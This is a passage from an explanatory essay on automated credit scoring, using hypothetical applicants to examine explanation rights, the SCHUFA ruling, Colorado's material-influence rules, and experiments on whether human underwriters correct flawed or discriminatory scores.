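An underwriter can't resolve some disputes, because the parties can agree on the payments and still disagree about who owes the debt. In *Milgram v. JPMorgan Chase*, also summarised by Consumer Reports, an employee had opened a credit card in her employer's name and was convicted of identity theft. The bank still held the employer responsible because the bills had regularly been paid from the employer's accounts, and a US appeals court found the bank's investigation reasonable.

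### What one file can't reveal

The underwriter can find the outdated loan entry in Ms Brandt's file because a document contradicts it. If the underwriter has access to the formula, she can also see that the loan affects two indicators. But some faults remain hidden even when a file is complete and correct.

A reviewer may not be able to tell from a single file that an indicator stands in for a protected trait, such as sex or ethnic origin. Suppose a lender deducts 20 points for part-time work, and 40% of its female applicants work part-time compared with 10% of its male applicants. The deduction lowers women's scores by an average of 8 points and men's by 2. A reviewer who opens one woman's file will find an accurate entry and a deduction that also applies to men who work part-time. If the reviewer changes her recorded sex and reruns the score, it stays the same because the formula doesn't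 use sex.

Changing the trait does work if the system uses it directly. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) describes a Finnish man whose loan application was automatically rejected. He asked for an explanation and learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman, or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. A reviewer could have discovered this from his file alone by changing one entry at a time. To assess the part-time indicator, the lender would have to check across many applicants whether part-time work predicts default equally well for men and women. A reviewer may suspect a problem from the indicator's name, and should be able to report it to someone with the data.

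An excessive deduction can also remain after the formula is updated, because refused applicants leave no repayment records. Ms Brandt's lender refuses everyone who has three loans and spends more than 22.5% of income on debt, so a modeller who works from the lender's own loans can only guess how these people would have repaid. Similarly, few people whose repaid loans the bureau still lists as open get a new loan, so few can show that their recorded debts were misleading.

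No document in Ms Brandt's file could reveal this, because the missing evidence is how other people repaid. To get that evidence, the lender could accept a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off, or check how people it refused later repaid other lenders. Applicants whom underwriters approve despite the cut-off are a poor substitute for a random sample, because the underwriters chose them for being unusual. A reviewer looking at a single file is also unlikely to notice a credit bureau error that affects many files at once.

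### Do explanations help?

An explanation of the score could help an applicant or a reviewer find errors, but only if it includes the right information. The leading EU ruling on such explanations is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". According to the referring court in Vienna, the firm also gave her a score that indicated very good credit, although it had rated her not creditworthy in the actual profiling.

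The Court held that people subject to solely automated decisions can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data. It found that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough. Dun & Bradstreet had to explain any difference between its actual result and the one it gave the woman. A company that relies on trade secrets must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see.

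The Court also suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. This could mislead Ms Brandt. Suppose the lender tells her that it would have accepted her if her debt payments had been no more than €585 a month. That is true, since €585 is 22.5% of her income, but it assumes she still has three loans. She actually pays €650, so even if she realised that the lender had used the wrong total, she would conclude that the right one was still too high, and she might not appeal. It would be much more useful to tell her what the result would have been without the €416 loan.

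A list of the three loans would help her even more. The Court treats this separately, under the right of access to personal data, which lets people check that their data are correct. A lender should send the data with the explanation, because an explanation based on a false input can look normal. If the lender explained only the two indicators, Ms Brandt and Mr Lindner would get identical letters.

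US law also gives applicants reasons and data by separate routes. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give a refused applicant the specific main reasons for the refusal or tell her that she can ask for them. If it refused her because of a credit report, it must also tell her that she can get a free copy from the bureau and dispute inaccurate information, as the FTC explained in testimony to Congress. Ms Brandt's reasons might be high payments relative to income and too many open loans. Although these would correctly explain her score, they would be wrong about her finances. She could still use them to work out which part of the credit report to read.

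Colorado law would let her ask for more details, including the system's name and the types, categories and sources of personal data it used. A lender could answer that it used payment data from a credit bureau without mentioning that it had counted three loans. She would have to request the data itself to find that out.

The Dutch data protection authority's draft guidance of April 2026 comes closer to providing what an input audit needs. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), an organisation should explain on request which personal data it used as factors in a decision, how it weighted those factors, and what intermediate results the system produced. Ms Brandt could then see the payments of €1,066, the 41%, the three loans and the score of 573 together. The draft applies only to decisions without meaningful human involvement and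 may differ from the final guidance. People also have to ask for the explanation, and in a Dutch survey of 1,480 people that PPC Land mentions, nearly two in five didn't know they had a right to human intervention.

For complex models, lenders can use software that divides a score among its indicators. Two well-known methods are SHAP and LIME. SHAP starts from an average score and assigns each indicator part of the difference between that average and the applicant's score. LIME builds a simpler model that imitates the original one for similar applicants. With a formula like Ms Brandt's, SHAP comes down to this for each indicator:

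Contribution = points per unit × (applicant's value − average value)

Suppose the average applicant spends 20% of income on debt and has two loans, which gives a score of 630. Ms Brandt scores 57 points lower. The method assigns −42 points to her debt share (−2 × (41 − 20)) and −15 points to her number of loans (−15 × (3 − 2)). If the lender instead compares her with accepted applicants, who average 15% and one loan, the contributions become −52 and −30. Her file and the formula haven't changed, but her number of loans now seems to matter twice as much.

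Neither calculation singles out the €416 loan, which lowered her score by 32 points through one indicator and 15 through the other. The method divides the score among indicators, but the mistake is in a record used to calculate both. If the lender removed each loan in turn and recalculated the score, it would find that this one lowered it by 47 points. That wouldn't prove the entry was wrong, but the underwriter would know which closing statement to ask for.

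PPC Land reports that the Dutch draft cites an interdisciplinary study which found that none of these techniques yet explains a decision completely enough for the person affected to check it. The authority sees no technique that explains the most opaque models well enough, and it wants organisations to find out, before using such a model, whether they can meet their duty to explain. It also rejects asking a language model to explain its own decision. Only experiments can show whether explanations lead reviewers to make better decisions. Even with an opaque model, a lender can show Ms Brandt the loans on her file and run the score again without the one she has repaid.

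## How much did the automated result determine the decision?

Suppose nobody notices the repaid loan. An underwriter reads Ms Brandt's file, sees the score of 573 and refuses her application. The underwriter might have refused anyone who appeared to pay €1,066 a month out of €2,600, whatever their score, or she might have approved the application if the software had shown her no score. Her notes could look the same in both cases. The score's influence is the difference it makes to her decision. EU and Colorado law both attach consequences to that influence, but neither sets out a way to measure it.

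### The SCHUFA case

The leading EU case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), C-634/21, decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union and better known as the SCHUFA case. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and to erase some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96%, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). It described its methods in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

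OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of Hesse, who rejected her complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether a credit bureau that calculates a score is itself making an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on that score.

Article 22 has three conditions. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The Court of Justice applied these conditions to the score rather than to the lender's refusal. It held that "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. SCHUFA's calculation was automated, and the result significantly affected OQ because lenders drew strongly on such scores. A bank employee's involvement therefore doesn't necessarily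 take the score outside Article 22, because "solely" refers to how SCHUFA produces the score.

The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ couldn't demand an explanation of the scoring from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything. She could ask the bank, but a bank generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score. Companies could avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

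Much of the ruling depends on facts that the Court of Justice did not establish itself:

| Point | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Calculating a credit score can be a "decision" | The Court of Justice held this |
| SCHUFA's scoring is profiling | Nobody disputed it |
| Lenders draw strongly on the score | The wording of the Wiesbaden court's question |
| A low score leads a bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases" | The Wiesbaden court's finding of fact |
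| German law authorises the scoring | The Court of Justice left this to the Wiesbaden court |

The finding that banks refuse people with low scores in "almost all cases" doesn't by itself show that the scores cause the refusals, since people with low scores often have debts that would worry any lender. But the Wiesbaden court also said that the score normally determines whether and on what terms a lender contracts with someone. The Bayreuth court's finding that banks regularly refuse such people without further checks also suggests that the scores cause the refusals, because if nobody at the bank looks any further, no independent judgement could explain them. This inference is much weaker for a bank whose underwriters read every file.

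The Court of Justice didn't set a threshold for "strongly", though it also described the score's role as "determining", which suggests a high bar. Verfassungsblog points out that the same score could be a decision when one bank uses it as its only criterion and not when another bank treats it as one factor among several. This is a problem for credit bureaus, which have to give people certain information before processing their data, when they may not know how their customers will use the score. One solution would be to treat every credit bureau score as a decision, which would be simpler but would also cover scores that hardly affect anyone.

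The ruling didn't outlaw SCHUFA's scores either, because national law can authorise automated decisions if it provides suitable safeguards. The Wiesbaden court thought that only paragraph 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act could provide that authority, and seriously doubted that it did. Paragraph 31 regulates the use of a score, whereas the case concerned its calculation. The Court of Justice told the Wiesbaden court to check whether paragraph 31 provided the authority, and added that a national law can't authorise profiling that disregards the GDPR's general principles and its conditions for lawful processing.

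Ms Brandt's case differs from OQ's because her lender buys a list of loans from the bureau and calculates the score itself. The bureau supplied facts rather than a prediction, so Article 22 would most likely apply to the lender. The lender also knows the formula, which removes the gap that worried the Court. The remaining question is whether the underwriter who signed the refusal had any actual influence on it.

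### Colorado's "materially influence" test

Colorado's act has a lower threshold. It applies when an automated output "materially influences" a decision, which means the output must be more than a de minimis (trivial) factor and must affect the outcome. The act's examples of affecting the outcome include scoring, ranking, recommending and "otherwise meaningfully altering how" someone makes a decision. That last phrase conflates the decision process with its outcome, because a score can change how an underwriter works without changing what she decides. California's threshold is much higher, since its rules apply only where the system substantially replaces human decision-making, as Zweifel-Keegan notes.

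The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (August 2026) proposed two standards for when an output is de minimis. Under Standard 1, an output is de minimis only if its impact is trifling, trivial or incidental. It doesn't become de minimis just because another factor in the file mattered more. Under Standard 2, an output is de minimis if it isn't a substantial factor, and a lender could argue that independent information played a significantly larger role.

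Both standards came with the same rebuttable presumption, which means that regulators assume material influence unless the company proves otherwise. The presumption applies to scores, rankings, recommendations and similar outputs if:

- the output concerns the person about whom the company is deciding
- the decision-maker reviews it before or during the decision, or the company uses it to screen the data she sees
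- the decision is consistent with it.

Suppose that Ms Ortiz, who scored 605 against a cut-off of 610, applied to a lender in Colorado. If the underwriter saw the 605 and refused her, the presumption applies. Under Standard 1, the lender could rebut it by showing that the underwriter recorded an independent judgement before the score was available, or never looked at the score. It could also point to another decisive rule, documented in advance and applied consistently. The notice's example is a minimum grade average, and a lender's might be a rule against lending to anyone with a recent bankruptcy. The cut-off of 610 probably wouldn't qualify, because that rule is how the score affects the decision.

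Under Standard 2, the lender would instead show that the underwriter independently reviewed substantial other information, that this information supported the refusal, and that she had the authority and knowledge to decide on that basis. It wouldn't have to show that she did any of this before seeing the score, so an underwriter who saw 605 and then searched the file for reasons to refuse could produce very similar paperwork. Standard 2 mostly tests whether the underwriter was in a position to decide for herself, while Standard 1 comes closer to testing the score's influence on her decision.

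The regulators chose Standard 2 for their interim draft of 6 October, according to Crenshaw, and kept the presumption. According to Mondaq's summary of the draft, evidence that could rebut the presumption included whether the decision-maker consulted the output, analysed substantial primary evidence, had the necessary expertise and authority, applied a consistent threshold or reached a different result from the output. The draft also considered whether internal materials direct staff to treat the output as authoritative, and whether the system processes data that the decision-maker couldn't reasonably review or replicate. These last two additions are useful because they concern how the company works, which one underwriter's notes can't establish. If the lender instructs staff in its manual to follow the score except in extraordinary cases, a thoughtful paragraph in Ms Ortiz's file is less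 convincing.

The presumption of influence is broad. *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (National Law Review, 2026) describes an example from the October draft in which a tool scores employees for promotion. The presumption applies even if the manager also interviews every candidate and reads their files.

Crenshaw objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. He argues that it covers a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same answer as an accurate tool, so it penalises accuracy and gives companies less reason to pay for human review. He wants regulators to stop using consistency with the outcome as a trigger and ask instead whether other information played a significantly larger role. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that some speakers at the hearing on 26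 October wanted a test of how far the decision-maker relied on the tool, while others supported the presumption.

Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) says that, under the adopted rules, an output may materially influence a decision if the decision-maker reviews it, if the company uses it to filter, organise or narrow the information she considers, or if the company uses it to decide without meaningful human involvement. The third condition matters for lenders that refuse people automatically, because the August presumption mentioned outputs that a decision-maker reviews or that screen her data, and an automatic refusal might involve no decision-maker. The firm expects enforcement to clarify what evidence is enough to prove an independent decision, and it advises companies to document how people evaluate the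 output. A lender that plans to rely on the October grounds for rebuttal should first check them against the adopted text.

### A trial with 400 files

Crenshaw is right that an underwriter's agreement with the score doesn't prove deference to it. To tell whether the score influenced decisions, a lender has to find out what its underwriters decide when they can't see the score.

Suppose a lender takes 400 applications that scored below its cut-off and splits them at random into two groups of 200. Underwriters see the score for one group but not for the other, and have the same documents and the same time for both. Without the score, they refuse 120 of 200. With it, they refuse 190 of 200. The influence is

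Influence = refusal rate with the score − refusal rate without it = 95% − 60% = 35 percentage points

Random assignment makes the two groups similar apart from chance, so the lender doesn't need to ask underwriters why they decided as they did. At another lender, underwriters might also refuse 190 of 200 applications when they see the score, but 188 of 200 when they don't. Both lenders would report 95% agreement, though at the second, showing the score raised the refusal rate by only one percentage point.

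The average can hide large differences between applicants. Suppose that half of the files in each group scored from 560 to 609, and the other half scored lower:

| Score | Refused without seeing the score | Refused after seeing the score | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 560 to 609 | 40 of 100 | 92 of 100 | 52 points |
| Below 560 | 80 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 18 points |
| All files | 120 of 200 | 190 of 200 | 35 points |

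The score matters most for people like Ms Brandt and Mr Lindner, who are not far below the cut-off. Most people with lower scores would have been rejected anyway.

With 200 files in each group, chance alone could plausibly shift the 35 points to anywhere between about 28 and 42. With only 20 files in each group and the same refusal rates, the range would be roughly 10 to 60, which is too wide to be much use. If only two or three underwriters take part, the result may not hold for their colleagues.

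The trial is also easy to spoil. If underwriters know that every file in it scored below the cut-off, they know the result without seeing the score, so the lender should mix in files that scored above it. The lender also has to hide the system's recommendation, any bureau score in the credit report, and the name of the queue if it reveals the result. If the formula is as short as Ms Brandt's, experienced underwriters could work out the score in their heads, so the lender would have to ask them not to.

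Letting a random draw decide who gets a loan would be hard to justify. The lender could use closed files, although underwriters may be more generous when no money is at stake. With live applications, the lender could send every refusal from either group to a second underwriter before the refusal takes effect, and calculate the automated result's influence from the first underwriter's decisions only.

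A large influence isn't necessarily bad. The additional 70 refusals could include many people who would have defaulted, in which case the score improved the decisions. They could also include Ms Brandt. The trial shows how much the score changed decisions, but the lender needs other evidence to tell whether it improved them.

Crenshaw has a point in the dispute over Colorado's presumption, which would cover all 190 refusals in the group that saw the score. The score caused only about 70 of them, and the other 120 or so applicants would have been refused anyway. But the files don't show which ones. The lender can find out more by hiding the score from underwriters or asking them to record a view before seeing it. A refused applicant can do neither, which is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the lender. The presumption also leaves the lender free to refuse, although it leads to notices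 and to rights of correction and review, which cost money.

The SCHUFA finding about "almost all cases" is closer to the 95% in this example than to the 35 points. Neither the EU nor Colorado specifies how many points would be enough. An influence of 35 points is very unlikely to be trivial under Colorado's test, but a bureau might argue that a score that changes one decision in three doesn't determine the outcome. That argument would be harder to make for applicants who scored from 560 to 609, because showing the score more than doubled their refusal rate.

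### What an override rate leaves out

Most lenders won't have run a trial, but they can count overrides. In the group that saw the score, underwriters approved 10 of the 200 applicants whom the system would have refused, an override rate of 5%. These approvals show that underwriters can override the system in practice, which matters if the lender claims they have the authority to do so. The rate doesn't show what happened in the other 190 files, and the second lender in the example has the same rate even though the score had a very different influence on its decisions.

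The override rate also depends on which files reach the underwriters. Suppose a lender refers only scores from 590 to 609, and its underwriters override 20 of 100 refusals. The lender then lowers the bottom of the band to 560, which adds 200 refusals of weaker applications, 10 of which the underwriters override. The rate drops from 20% to 10%, although the underwriters are as independent as before.

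Override rates based on only a few files are even less informative. An underwriter who overrides 5% of refusals in the long run has about a 36% chance of overriding none in a batch of 20 (0.95²⁰). A manager who looks at one week's work could easily conclude that she never disagrees with the score.

Some of the most useful reviews don't count as overrides. If the underwriter deletes Ms Brandt's repaid loan and reruns the score, the system produces 620 and recommends acceptance. If the underwriter then accepts, a log that compares only the final score with the final decision would show no disagreement, even though the review reversed the outcome. A lender should therefore count corrected inputs and changed outcomes separately from overrides.

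### Writing down a view before seeing the score

A lender can also collect evidence on every file by changing the order of the work. The underwriter reads the application without the score, then records a provisional decision and her reasons. The software saves them with a timestamp and then shows her the score. She can keep her decision or change it, but she has to explain any change.

Suppose underwriters do this for 200 files below the cut-off. They provisionally refuse 120 and accept 80. After seeing the scores, they change 50 acceptances to refusals and 5 refusals to acceptances, which leaves 165 refusals. They have changed 55 decisions, but the number of refusals has risen by only 45, or 22.5 percentage points, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. The trial with two separate groups would show only this net effect.

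The 22.5 points are also lower than the 35 in the earlier trial, which could easily happen if underwriters don't like abandoning a view they have just written down. Recording a view first may therefore reduce the score's influence as well as measure it, so the lender shouldn't assume that underwriters who work in the usual order would behave the same way.

For a single applicant, a judgment the underwriter recorded before seeing the score is probably the best evidence available. The Colorado Department of Law listed this kind of evidence under Standard 1. If Ms Ortiz's underwriter wrote "refuse, payments too high for her current income" at 10:04 and saw the score of 605 at 10:06, the score probably didn't cause the refusal. If the underwriter first wrote "accept, new contract covers the payments" and then refused after seeing the score, without finding anything new, the score almost certainly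 changed the decision.

Reasons that she writes after seeing the score are much weaker evidence. For example, "High payments and three open loans" only describes Ms Brandt's two indicators, and someone who had looked only at the score and its explanation could have written it.

The method can also fail, because underwriters under time pressure may enter "refuse" for every file, knowing that they can change it once they see the score. The lender could check for this by including some files that plainly deserve acceptance. Without the score, an underwriter might also miss something on her first reading that she would otherwise have noticed. She sees the score before making the final decision, but the second look takes time, so a lender with hundreds of refusals a day might use the method only for a random sample. The lender would then learn about its underwriters in general, but would still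 have no record of what the underwriter first thought about any applicant outside the sample.

### Influence before anyone opens the file

An automated result can decide a lot before an underwriter starts reading. Suppose 900 applicants a day score below the cut-off. The system automatically refuses the 500 who score below 560 and sends the other 400 to underwriters, who see their scores. If the refusal rates from the trial apply, the numbers look like this:

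| Applicants | Refused under this system | Refused if underwriters read every file without scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 below 560 | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| 400 from 560 to 609 | 368 | 160 | 208 |
| All 900 | 868 | 560 | 308 |

A trial that covered only the referred files would find the 208 extra refusals but miss the other 100, which were refused automatically without an underwriter opening the file. To find those, the lender would have to send underwriters a random sample of its automatic refusals with the scores removed.

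The order of the files can have a similar effect. Suppose the software puts the applicants it rates safest at the top of the queue. Underwriters spend ten minutes on each of these, and by late afternoon they have two minutes left for each of the others. They may never see a score, but they soon learn that the applicants at the bottom are rated riskier. The lender could test for this effect by shuffling the queue on randomly chosen days and comparing refusal rates for applicants with similar scores on shuffled and ordinary days. If applicants the software ranks low are refused less often on shuffled days, the ranking affected the result even though an underwriter made every decision. The Home Office defended its visa tool by saying that it only allocated applications, but that didn't address this possibility.

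Colorado's regulators addressed part of the problem by extending the presumption to outputs that screen the decision-maker's data. But the act excludes tools that people use solely to organise, route or present information for human review. A queue sorted by application date would presumably be excluded. A lender would have difficulty describing a queue sorted by predicted default as mere organisation, because it ranks the applicants.

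### What one underwriter can know

For a single file, an underwriter can show which documents she read and when, whether she had a view before she saw the score, and whether she was allowed to approve the loan. She can also rerun the score without the €416 loan and show that the result changes. But once she has seen the score of 573, she can't reliably say what she would have decided without it. She may believe she would have refused Ms Brandt anyway, and she may be right, but she has no way to check.

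The lender can't determine this for Ms Brandt either, but it can estimate the odds. In the trial, underwriters refused 92 of 100 applicants with scores from 560 to 609 when they saw the score, and 40 of 100 when they didn't. If seeing the score never turns a refusal into an acceptance, about 52 of those 92 refusals, or 57%, happened because the underwriter saw it. The score therefore more likely than not changed the decision for someone in Ms Brandt's position. For an applicant below 560, the figure is 18 of 98, or 18%, so the score probably didn't change the decision.

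Unlike the lender, a credit bureau can't run the trial on its own, because it doesn't see how underwriters decide without the score. After the SCHUFA ruling, a bureau that wants to argue that its scores fall outside Article 22 needs evidence from the lenders that use them, and the answer may vary from one lender to the next.

Applicants have to rely on what the lender tells them. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would have required refusal notices to describe the role of both the system and any human reviewer. In one example, an employer tells an unsuccessful candidate that it gave the automated score the same weight as its interviewers' scores. But scores with equal weight can have unequal influence. Suppose a lender averages a mark from its software with a mark from an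 underwriter. The software's marks range from 20 to 90, while the underwriters give nearly everyone between 60 and 70. The software can move the average by up to 35 points and the underwriter by only 5. Applicants would learn more if the lender told them how often underwriters refuse people with similar automated scores when they see the score, and how often they do so when they don't see it.

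## Do reviewers correct wrong and discriminatory results?

The invented trial with 400 files measured how much the score changed decisions, but not whether it improved them. Researchers have tried to measure improvement in experiments on human review, but their results seem to conflict. Some find that people improve on automated advice, and others that people make it worse. This is partly because a review can succeed or fail in at least four ways.

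Suppose a lender gives two underwriters the same 1,000 automated refusals from closed files, and knows from other lenders' records which applicants later repaid. The system was right about 900 applicants and wrong about 100, 50 men and 50 women. Underwriter A distrusts the system and overrides it often. Underwriter B overrides it only when something looks plainly wrong.

| | System alone | Underwriter A | Underwriter B |
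|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right decisions out of 1,000) | 900 | 870 | 911 |
| Detection of wrong advice (out of 100) | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| Rejection of correct advice (out of 900) | 0 | 90 | 9 |
| Differences between groups (good applicants still refused) | 50 men, 50 women | 20 men, 20 women | 35 men, 45 women |

Reviewer A catches three times as many mistakes as Reviewer B, but the lender would have made better decisions without her. Reviewer B improves accuracy but leaves 80 good applicants without a loan. She also creates a gap between men and women that the system didn't have, because 15 of the 20 wrongly rejected applicants she approved were men.

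For each underwriter:

Change in right decisions = wrong refusals × detection rate − correct refusals × rate of rejecting correct advice

For A this is 100 × 0.6 − 900 × 0.1 = −30. The better the system, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it. If a bank refuses 900 people a day and only nine of the refusals are wrong, an underwriter who catches six of the nine improves accuracy only if she approves at most five of the other 891. Accuracy also counts wrong refusals and wrong approvals equally, but neither Mr Lindner nor a lender that loses €5,000 on a default would give them equal weight.

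### Professionals with a discriminatory model

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany would correct a system that discriminates (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). About half came from banking and half from human resources.

The researchers first had 528 members of the public play a game. Each received a loan of 100 tokens, worth about €4.30. The loan grew to 300 tokens, and the borrower then decided how much to repay. The bankers later saw twelve pairs of these borrowers and chose one from each pair to lend to. They knew each borrower's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and the researchers paid them according to what one of their chosen borrowers had repaid. The human resources staff did a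 similar task in which they hired people to add up numbers. The researchers also knew how the rejected borrowers had behaved, which is an advantage over real loan data.

One group of professionals decided without advice. Another got recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The third got recommendations from a "generic" model that used both, and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned the third group that relying on its model might lead them to discriminate.

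Even when a model clearly preferred one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time, which is not far from tossing a coin. They followed the discriminatory model as often as the fair one. In the full report, Gaudeul and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, also give the average repayments for the bankers:

| Tokens repaid on average | No advice | Fair model | Generic model |
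|---|---|---|---|
| By the borrowers the bankers chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| By the borrowers the model recommended | n/a | 114.9 | 119.8 |

Without advice, the bankers did no better than chance, and neither model improved their choices. They would have earned the most by following the discriminatory model, so accuracy conflicted with equal treatment. The table probably exaggerates the models' advantage, because the researchers trained and tested them on the same 528 people.

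Without advice, participants overall favoured women, and the fair model removed this preference. According to the conference paper, the generic model turned it into discrimination against women. The full report is less consistent, since in its detailed results the generic model reduced the preference for women overall and reversed it among male participants. In both versions, the generic model made people less likely to choose Italians. The fair model did not remove German participants' bias against Italians.

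Advice that people often ignore can still change who gets a loan if they follow it when it suits them. Suppose a banker who prefers Germans accepts the model's advice whenever it recommends a German and rejects it whenever it recommends an Italian. He may look independent because he overrides half of the recommendations, but he lends only to Germans. Gaudeul and colleagues found a milder form of this, in which people followed the generic model more often when its preferences matched theirs. The researchers conclude that their participants were averse to algorithms rather than subject to automation bias.

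A lender couldn't discover any of this by asking its staff. How much participants said they relied on the model had no clear relation to how often they followed it, and those given the discriminatory model rated it as fair as the others rated theirs. The 13 participants interviewed afterwards generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

The experiment is limited as evidence about underwriting. The participants were professionals, but the task was an online game with a few euros at stake. The results on gender and nationality combine both professions, and bankers who decided without advice showed no bias on either. Participants couldn't ask for a loan agreement or phone an applicant, so the experiment can't show what an underwriter would do with Ms Brandt's closing statement. It does show that telling people a model discriminates may not be enough to make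 them correct it. It also weakens the case for system oversight that tests only the model, because a lender with the fair model would still have had to check its employees' final decisions for bias.

### Reviewers who know the customer

The bankers in the game had the same facts as the software, but Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, studied lenders who often know more. They were 428 suppliers that sold to businesses on credit and got credit scores and recommended credit limits from a platform called Credit2B. In late 2018 the researchers randomly gave about half of them an on-screen slider to raise or lower the recommended limits, and told them to use it to apply their expertise and private information. The other suppliers could also depart from the recommendations to some extent, so the experiment compares more discretion with less.

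Over the next two months, suppliers with the slider had a 13% larger reduction in late payment than those without it. They moved credit between customers without lending more overall, making many small cuts and fewer but larger increases. The benefit came mainly from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model had little information. The slider made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private ones with social media accounts.

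Late payment got worse with the slider where many suppliers competed for the same customer. Bad judgement could explain this, but the suppliers with the slider also had a much larger increase in orders, so some may have accepted more risk to win sales. A reviewer's decisions can meet her employer's standards even if they predict repayment poorly.

Costello and colleagues measured results for whole portfolios, so they can't say how many wrong recommendations the suppliers caught or how many right ones they rejected. They inferred use of the slider from the amounts lent and didn't compare borrowers by sex or ethnicity. Two months is a short time to judge credit, and Costello sat on the platform's advisory board. The biggest obstacle to applying the results to Mr Lindner is that his underwriter has never spoken to him, whereas a supplier may deal with its customers every week. The experiment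 supports a full human decision only if the underwriter learns something missing from the model's data, which in consumer lending usually means contacting the applicant.

She then has to combine what she learns with the score, which is hard. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found in an experiment that radiologists performed better on average when given information about the patient's context, but not when given AI predictions. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information, although both partly reflected the same facts.

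An underwriter can easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose 10% of applicants default, so the odds of default are 1 to 9, and high debt payments triple those odds to 3 to 9, a 25% chance of default. If an applicant's score is low only because of those payments, it adds no new information. An underwriter who treats it as a separate warning and triples the odds again gets 9 to 9, or 50%. She has read the file and taken the score into account, as the legal tests require, but her estimate is twice as high as it should be. The lender could reduce this risk by showing her which facts the score already includes.

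Experiments with insurance underwriters are hard to find, so the radiology results may be the nearest evidence for life insurers whose staff assess medical reports. Some evidence on overrides outside credit is less discouraging. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) found that giving a banker the final say over AI-generated investment advice didn't lower the quality of the advice, and that customers were more willing to follow it. But applicants can't ignore a refusal the way investors can ignore bad advice.

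### Loan officers with the final say

A lender in China's Zhejiang province gives its loan officers much more time per application than a European underwriter with 200 refusals a day would have. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied its loans to small business owners. From 2021 to mid-2023, an AI model decided every application by itself. After regulators capped interest rates, the lender could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover the risk, and the model refused so many applicants that the business did not grow as planned. The lender then hired loan officers, who now read the model's report, spend about 30 minutes in an online meeting with the applicant and the employee who took the application, and make the final decision.

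The model had recommended refusing 61% of the loans that officers approved in 2024. Chen and colleagues compared the profit on the approved loans with an estimate of what the company would have earned by following the model. The officers did better in 52% of cases, but on average they did slightly worse, by about 0.5% of the amount lent.

A lender interested only in profit might conclude that the officers aren't worth their salaries. Someone who believes in individual justice could point out that many people got loans the model would have refused, at little average cost to the company. The company also wanted more approvals, so the 61% doesn't mean the officers were especially independent.

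Chen and colleagues found that the value officers added varied widely between decisions. Officers added more when their notes contained information that is hard to put into a database, such as whether the borrower's family would help or why somebody had sued him. They added less when they had a personal connection to the borrower or to the colleague who brought in the application. They also added less when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and late on Fridays, when they might still be short of a weekly target.

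Tiredness also affected officers, who did slightly worse at the busiest times of day and in the half hour before dinner. Their performance fell more on complicated applications, such as those where the borrower had loans elsewhere or the officer didn't know the industry. Of the variation that the researchers' statistical model could explain, complexity and fatigue together accounted for 38 percentage points, incentives and personal connections for 14, and the additional information for 10.

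The Chinese officers added less value on complicated files, and *Rise of the Machines* found a similar weakness among human underwriters of car loans. These findings complicate a common argument for human review. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, calls human judgement indispensable in lending, particularly in ambiguous cases. A complicated file may well need a person, but the extra attention could make the decision worse if that person lacks time or relevant experience.

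In July 2024 the company began to count defaults explicitly when it evaluated officers. After that, the additional information helped more and most of the problems with incentives did less damage, but complexity and fatigue did more damage, perhaps because the officers had more to think about. Changing a bonus scheme can therefore improve one part of the review and worsen another unless the lender also reduces the workload.

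This is good evidence for system oversight, because the study had to compare many loans to show that approvals on Friday evenings tend to be less profitable. The study is observational, though, so the officers who took more notes may have differed in other ways. It also covers only approved loans and measures profit, so it can't show how many good applicants the officers refused or whether they treated men and women alike.

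### Do explanations make overrides better?

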